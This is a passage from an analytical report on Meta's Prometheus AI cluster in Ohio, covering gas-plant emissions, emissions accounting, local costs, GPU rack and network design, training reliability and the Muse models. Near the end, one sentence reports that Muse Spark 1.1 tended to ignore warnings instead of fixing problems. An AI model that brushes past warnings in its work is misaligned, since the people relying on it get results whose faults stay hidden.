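Actual emissions should be lower, because a plant's potential emissions normally assume that every machine runs at full output all year, which would be 307.5 megawatts here. If emissions fell in proportion to output, South would emit about 985,000 tons a year at the permitted 200 megawatts.

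Electricity from South also produces about a fifth more carbon than electricity from the local grid. The permit figure works out to about 0.51 metric tons per megawatt-hour at full output, while Meta's 2024 data for New Albany imply 0.42 for grid electricity.

Will-Power, the Williams subsidiary that operates the plant, is responsible for its emissions under the air permits. Its contract with Meta's subsidiary Sidecat allows Ohio to treat the plant and the data center as separate sources of pollution. Plants of this kind need a stricter federal permit if they could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. South's figure is 238.6 tons, and Becker's figure for Neo is 243.3 tons. If Ohio treated the plant and the data center as one source, any emissions from Meta's backup generators would count toward the same limit.

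Companies normally report emissions from fuel they burn as Scope 1 and emissions from electricity they buy as Scope 2. South's emissions are Scope 1 for Williams, which burns the gas, but they would ordinarily also appear in Meta's Scope 2 because Meta buys the electricity. Measured AI's conclusion that none of them enter Meta's own climate accounts is therefore too strong.

These emissions may not appear in the figure that Meta emphasizes, however. Companies can report Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method counts the emissions from producing the electricity, and the market-based method lets a company subtract its purchases of clean energy. For 2024, Meta reported 216,600 metric tons at New Albany by the first method and zero by the second. Meta says it matches all of the site's electricity use with clean and renewable energy. It has contracts for 836 megawatts of solar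 and wind power in Ohio and Indiana, with 396 megawatts already operating, but these purchases don't reduce the emissions from the stacks at Socrates South.

### Bills, taxes and noise

More than 50 people came to the siting board's hearing on October 6, 2026, and at least 20 of the roughly 25 speakers opposed the proposed plant on environmental grounds, according to *Public hearing on another gas-fired power plant for a data center set* (Miller, 2026). The board had already scheduled a hearing on another 450-megawatt plant, which would be the seventh gas plant in western Licking County.

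Electricity bills are another concern. WYSU (2026) reported that data centers were driving up bills in Ohio. The board says off-grid plants avoid this. *Central Ohio Data Center Will Have Its Own Power Plant* (Beasley, 2026) quotes board spokesman Matthew Butler on Socrates the Younger: "Taxpayers and ratepayers will not pay any of the costs."

This is a fair answer for the cost of building the plant, but Meta's expansion has other costs to the public. The campus falls under Ohio's sales-tax law for data centers, which exempts qualifying equipment. Green Chapel is also on the shared grid, so even if Meta pays for the substation and the lines, another 250 megawatts of demand can still raise wholesale prices across the region.

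One drawback of an isolated plant is that its spare capacity can't help anyone else. Pete DiSanto of the power company Enchanted Rock told Power Magazine that such plants are a "missed opportunity to strengthen the grid". On a cool day with all its machines working, Socrates South could produce about 100 megawatts more than it is allowed to deliver, but it has no way to send the surplus to its neighbors.

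Among supporters, Fisher and Abi-Nader credit Socrates South with more than 6,300 construction jobs and $53 million in state and local taxes during construction. The jobs figure is surprisingly high for a 20-acre plant, because Meta reports a peak of just over 5,000 construction workers for its whole campus. The figure probably includes jobs at suppliers and local businesses.

The best-documented noise complaint in New Albany involves Google, whose data center is across the road from Meta's. In July 2025 Google switched on 28 cooling fans that people could hear almost half a mile away. Residents complained to the city council, and the city's law director reviewed the case. Google then put up temporary sound walls and agreed to rebuild the cooling towers in the summer of 2026.

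### What the nuclear agreements can do

In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with the nuclear companies Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo. Together with a deal with Constellation Energy, these agreements cover up to 6.6 gigawatts by 2035. Meta named Prometheus as one of the beneficiaries.

None of this power can reach tents that run only on the Socrates plants, because those plants are not connected to the grid. The reactors could supply Meta's grid-connected buildings in the sense that they feed the same regional grid. The agreements also give Meta clean energy to count against its emissions.

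Little of the nuclear power will come from new, nearby plants any time soon. Vistra's share includes 2.1 gigawatts from existing plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, which already supply other customers. Oklo plans 1.2 gigawatts of new reactors in Pike County, Ohio, in the same transmission zone as New Albany, but Cleanview expects them around 2030 at the earliest. By then the Green Chapel agreement will have expired. Cleanview thinks Meta will probably connect the tents to the grid when its ten-year gas contract ends, which would be around 2036.

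## What Meta reports about the machine and its training runs

Most of the evidence about the computers inside the buildings comes from Meta. In *Inside Prometheus* (October 2026), Lee, Bayani and colleagues wrote that Meta had completed the first phase of the cluster and that the cluster had hundreds of thousands of GPUs. They list conventional halls, AI-optimized halls and tents among its buildings. This supports what Epoch AI concluded from the warm roofs in August, that some of the tents were working.

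Lee and colleagues work for Meta and published their figures on its engineering blog. Outsiders can't check most of these figures. Two technical papers by Meta staff from earlier in 2026 provide some comparisons, some of which are unflattering.

### Racks of 72 GPUs

The basic unit of Prometheus is a group of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, Nvidia's short-range connection, which lets them exchange data quickly enough to act as one large processor. In the previous generation, the H100, these groups had eight GPUs.

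Meta has two versions so far. Catalina uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, in two connected racks of 36 GPUs each. According to Measured AI, Clemente uses the newer GB300 and fits all 72 GPUs into one rack, with power supplies, batteries and network switches in a second. Lee and colleagues say a third version, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, will arrive soon.

Nvidia's GB200 design has one CPU for every two GPUs. Meta gave each GPU its own CPU, which left room for twice as many network cards and doubled each GPU's connection to the rest of the cluster to 800 gigabits per second. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) explain that they wanted the faster connection because they expected these GPUs to become part of a one-gigawatt cluster.

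Cooling was harder because a GB200 GPU can draw up to 1,200 watts and needs liquid cooling, while Meta's older halls have only air cooling. In those halls, Catalina has two cooling racks beside each GPU rack to move heat from the liquid into the room's air. As a result, 72 GPUs take up six racks.

Meta also runs the chips below their maximum power. Ardestani and colleagues calculated that 150 megawatts could supply 74,000 GPUs at 1,200 watts or 86,000 at 960 watts. Each GPU is slightly slower at the lower setting, but the whole cluster does about 11% more work. After measuring the racks' actual power use, they raised the limit to 1,020 watts.

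### 83,000 GPUs that Epoch AI may have missed

Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150-megawatt data center with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. They don't name the site, but it is very probably Meta's original New Albany campus. It has five conventional air-cooled buildings and belongs to a larger one-gigawatt AI cluster. Lee and colleagues say New Albany was a conventional site running web traffic two years ago, before Meta converted it.

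Epoch AI's estimate leaves out those five buildings. Their 150 megawatts appear to be IT power, since the site has 60 main switchboards and Meta traditionally budgeted 2.5 megawatts of IT power for each. Adding the 150 megawatts to Epoch AI's 471 megawatts gives about 621 megawatts for the cluster at the end of August 2026.

Measured AI's figure is consistent with this. Its article, which includes satellite imagery from May 2026, puts the installed AI computing at more than 500 megawatts. Epoch AI's estimate for that month was 368 megawatts, and adding the original buildings would bring it to 518. Measured AI doesn't explain how it got its figure, so it offers only modest support.

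### From one building to six campuses

Above the 72-GPU groups, Prometheus has two kinds of network. Measured AI gives the limits of each:

- The Disaggregated Scheduled Fabric (DSF) joins up to 18,432 GPUs, or 256 groups of 72. A switch sends data only when it has credit from the receiving end, which prevents traffic jams. Converge Digest reports that Meta developed it to handle the very large data flows that overload conventional networks.
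- The Non-Scheduled Fabric (NSF) joins up to 20,736 GPUs, or 288 groups. It has cheaper switches with less memory and steers data around busy links. Meta designed it for its largest clusters, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

The five buildings that Ardestani and colleagues describe hold about 16,600 GPUs each on average, so one such network can cover a whole building of that size.

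Backend aggregation (BAG) is the layer that joins these networks together. In July 2025, SemiAnalysis said it believed Meta would put all the sites on one network. Meta confirmed this in February 2026, when it published a description of BAG that named Prometheus as an example. BAG can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second between two regions (groups of neighboring data centers). A petabit is a million gigabits, so this is enough for 20,000 to 60,000 GPUs to send data at their full 800 gigabits per second.

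That is far fewer GPUs than the cluster has, and Meta doesn't try to give every GPU a full-speed path to every other. The connection from a building's network up to BAG is typically oversubscribed by about 4.5 to 1, meaning the building's GPUs can send about 4.5 times as much data as the connection can carry. If they all tried to send data out at full speed, each would get only about 178 gigabits per second. This works as long as most of the traffic stays inside the building.

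Long cables also increase the amount of data a switch must be able to store. When a switch runs low on memory for incoming data, it signals the sender to pause, but data keeps arriving until the signal reaches the sender and the fiber empties. On an 800-gigabit link 80 kilometers long, the switch has to absorb about 80 megabytes after sending the signal. Meta therefore uses switches with large memories for BAG.

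Kan and colleagues describe six campuses. Five are within 6 kilometers of each other, and the sixth is 75 to 80 kilometers away. A BAG layer on each campus connects up to five DSF networks or seven NSF networks, and a central hub with about 22 petabits per second of capacity connects the campuses.

Meta is already replacing parts of this network. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*, present a liquid-cooled switch rack with twice the previous generation's bandwidth, as well as separate backbones for distances too long for BAG.

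### Which training can be spread out

Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometer in glass fiber. A message therefore needs at least 500 microseconds to cover 100 kilometers, and 375 to 400 to reach the sixth campus. Kan and colleagues report that messages within one DSF or NSF network take 1 to 10 microseconds.

The effect of a half-millisecond delay depends on how often the GPUs have to wait for each other. A large model doesn't fit on one GPU, so thousands of GPUs each hold part of a copy. In one common arrangement, they divide each layer's calculation and exchange results about four times per layer. A model with 100 layers therefore needs about 400 exchanges for each small batch of data. These add 4 milliseconds if each takes 10 microseconds, but 160 milliseconds if each takes 400 microseconds, and the GPUs would then spend much of their time waiting.

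Separate copies of the model communicate much less. Each copy trains on different data and computes gradients, which indicate how the model should change. The copies combine their gradients at the end of each training step. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a step takes about 20 seconds on average. Even if combining the gradients took 100 consecutive trips to the sixth campus, the delay would be 40 milliseconds, or 0.2% of the step.

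This is why the system that Salpekar and colleagues designed keeps each copy inside one building and sends only gradients between buildings. Kan and colleagues are more cautious. They think Meta can do pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, within one region and spread only reinforcement learning more widely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Many GPUs can generate these attempts independently, and they need only an updated copy of the model periodically.

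The delay alone shouldn't stop Meta from pre-training across all six campuses. It would matter more for the links of up to 2,000 kilometers that Kan and colleagues expect between Meta's other large sites. Over 2,000 kilometers, 100 trips would take one second, or 5% of a 20-second step.

### Failures and spare GPUs

Early in the first phase, faults interrupted training on Prometheus about 1,000 times a day for every 8,000 GPUs, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian-language article based on The Register's reporting. At that rate, a job using 8,000 GPUs would have stopped every 86 seconds, or about every four training steps. Over the following year, Meta cut the number of interruptions to about 11 a day.

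NVLink connections were one of the main difficulties. The cluster has more than 600,000 of them, and even a slight loss of signal quality can make them drop out and reconnect. Meta now monitors the connections continuously and stress-tests the racks before using them.

Meta also keeps eight of the 72 GPUs in every group as spares, so only 64 work at any time. A failure still interrupts the job, but training restarts sooner because the replacement is already in the rack. One GPU in nine is therefore idle or broken, which comes to more than 100,000 if Prometheus reaches a million GPUs.

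If a GPU fails, Meta can also drop the copy of the model that uses it while the other copies continue training. Salpekar and colleagues explain why this becomes necessary at around 100,000 GPUs. They expected a failure every 18 minutes, and restarting everything took up to 10 minutes, which would leave only 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%. Restarting only the affected copy reduced the stall to 3 minutes and raised useful time to 80%.

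The repaired copy must catch up without delaying the others. It downloads the current state of the model from other GPUs while they work on the next step, and contributes a gradient of zero to that step. When the copies combine their gradients, it ends up with the same model as the rest. Salpekar and colleagues measured the recovery times on 98,000 GPUs, but tested the quality of the finished model with only 256, where they found no significant loss.

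### How reliable the training runs were

Lee and colleagues report that goodput, the share of a run that goes into useful progress, was above 85% in pre-training and above 90% in reinforcement learning for Muse Wonder, Meta's newest model family. If they counted only the working GPUs and left out the spares, pre-training goodput would be about 76% across all the GPUs Meta installed.

The average time between interruptions was about 47,000 GPU-hours, which is more than five years of work for one GPU. A run on 32,768 GPUs would reach that total, and so stop, about every 86 minutes. If interruptions caused all the lost time in pre-training, such a run would lose up to 13 minutes to each one.

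The table converts the published figures into the same two units.

| Training run or period | GPU-hours between interruptions | Interruptions a day per 8,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, early in the first phase | 192 | 1,000 |
| Prometheus, about a year later | 17,500 | 11 |
| Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s | 49,000 | 3.9 |
| Earlier Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs | 83,000 | 2.3 |
| Muse Wonder | 47,000 | 4.1 |
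| Prometheus after further fixes | 54,000 | 3.6 |
| Meta's target | 100,000 | 2 |

The figure of 11 interruptions a day doesn't match the 47,000 GPU-hours per interruption for Muse Wonder, which imply about four a day. Meta's two targets, 100,000 GPU-hours per interruption and two interruptions a day, agree with each other, so the units don't explain the difference. The 11 may cover every job on the cluster, including small experiments, or it may include faults that removed one copy of the model without stopping the run. It may also be an older figure.

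Muse Wonder's runs were no more reliable than Meta's earlier ones. Llama 3's training had one failure every three hours on 16,384 GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware, which is a slightly lower rate per GPU than Muse Wonder's. The 32,000-GPU job that Salpekar and colleagues describe had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. Each server had eight GPUs, so the job ran almost twice as long between interruptions, per GPU, as Muse Wonder. It also spent 95–97% of its time on effective training, though Meta may define that differently from goodput. The improvement from 1,000 interruptions to 11 therefore mostly reflects how badly the new racks worked at the start. But each new GPU does much more work than an H100, so Meta still gets more training done between interruptions.

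Lee and colleagues want the full million GPUs to work "in lockstep". At Muse Wonder's fault rate, a single job on a million GPUs would have a fault every 2.8 minutes. At Meta's target rate, it would have one every 6 minutes, which is still less time than Salpekar and colleagues needed to restart 98,000 GPUs. A job that large could make progress only if most of the cluster kept working through each failure.

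Working in step can also make a whole data center's power use swing suddenly, because all the GPUs calculate at once and then wait for data at once. Ardestani and colleagues smooth out these swings by giving idle GPUs meaningless calculations, which draw up to 800 watts per GPU and slow training by less than 3%. The method wastes electricity, but steady demand is especially useful for tents that depend on an isolated gas plant.

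### A million GPUs need more than a gigawatt

Meta's target of about a million GPUs doesn't fit in a one-gigawatt cluster. Measured AI gives about 140 kilowatts for a 72-GPU Catalina system:

1,000,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kilowatts ≈ 1.94 gigawatts

The 140 kilowatts are close to the racks' maximum. Meta budgets only about 98 kilowatts for the two GPU racks, but it also needs power for the network, storage and other servers. The site with 83,000 GPUs has 150 megawatts for all of this equipment, or 1.81 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, a million GPUs would need 1.81 gigawatts.

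Both results count only IT power. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other losses, the facility would need 2.2 to 2.7 gigawatts. Vera Rubin chips could raise this further if they continue the recent trend of rising power draw, since a GB200 GPU can already draw far more power than an H100.

ServerNews reports that Meta plans to reach one gigawatt with about a million GPUs, but that would supply only half the power the GPUs need. Lee and colleagues describe the cluster more loosely as "gigawatt-scale". A million GPUs fits the expansion to more than three gigawatts that Kan and colleagues describe better than it fits the original plan.

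By the same arithmetic, Epoch AI's current figure of 471 megawatts could supply 240,000 to 260,000 GPUs. Including the original five buildings would bring the total to between 325,000 and 345,000. Both estimates fit Meta's "hundreds of thousands" and are at most about a third of the target.

### The Muse models

Meta used the first phase of Prometheus to train its Muse models, according to Lee and colleagues. The tents can't have contributed much, because none was running when Meta released the first of these models and only four were running by late summer. Most of the training probably ran in the conventional, AI-optimized and leased halls.

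Meta committed much of the money before it knew how good the models would be. In *Muse Wonder*, a 2026 interview with the podcast Cheeky Pint, Zuckerberg recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or $200 billion without having seen the models.

The first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. Kan and colleagues reported that it trailed DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese open-weight models from around the same time, on most benchmarks. They also tried Muse Spark 1.1 before its release in July and judged it about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model GLM 5.2 at general agentic work, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 and the stronger Fable. Some of SemiAnalysis's engineers noticed that Muse Spark 1.1 tended to ignore warnings instead of fixing the problem, and the firm didn't move any of its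 work to the model.

*Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (Riley, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Wonder, a family of models for personal and professional agents, on October 12, 2026. Lee and colleagues call its performance on those tasks state of the art. This is Meta's own assessment, and it covers only agentic tasks. Kan and colleagues ran their tests three months too early to confirm or refute it. At the time, they didn't expect Meta to catch up with OpenAI or Anthropic before the end of 2026, even if everything went well.
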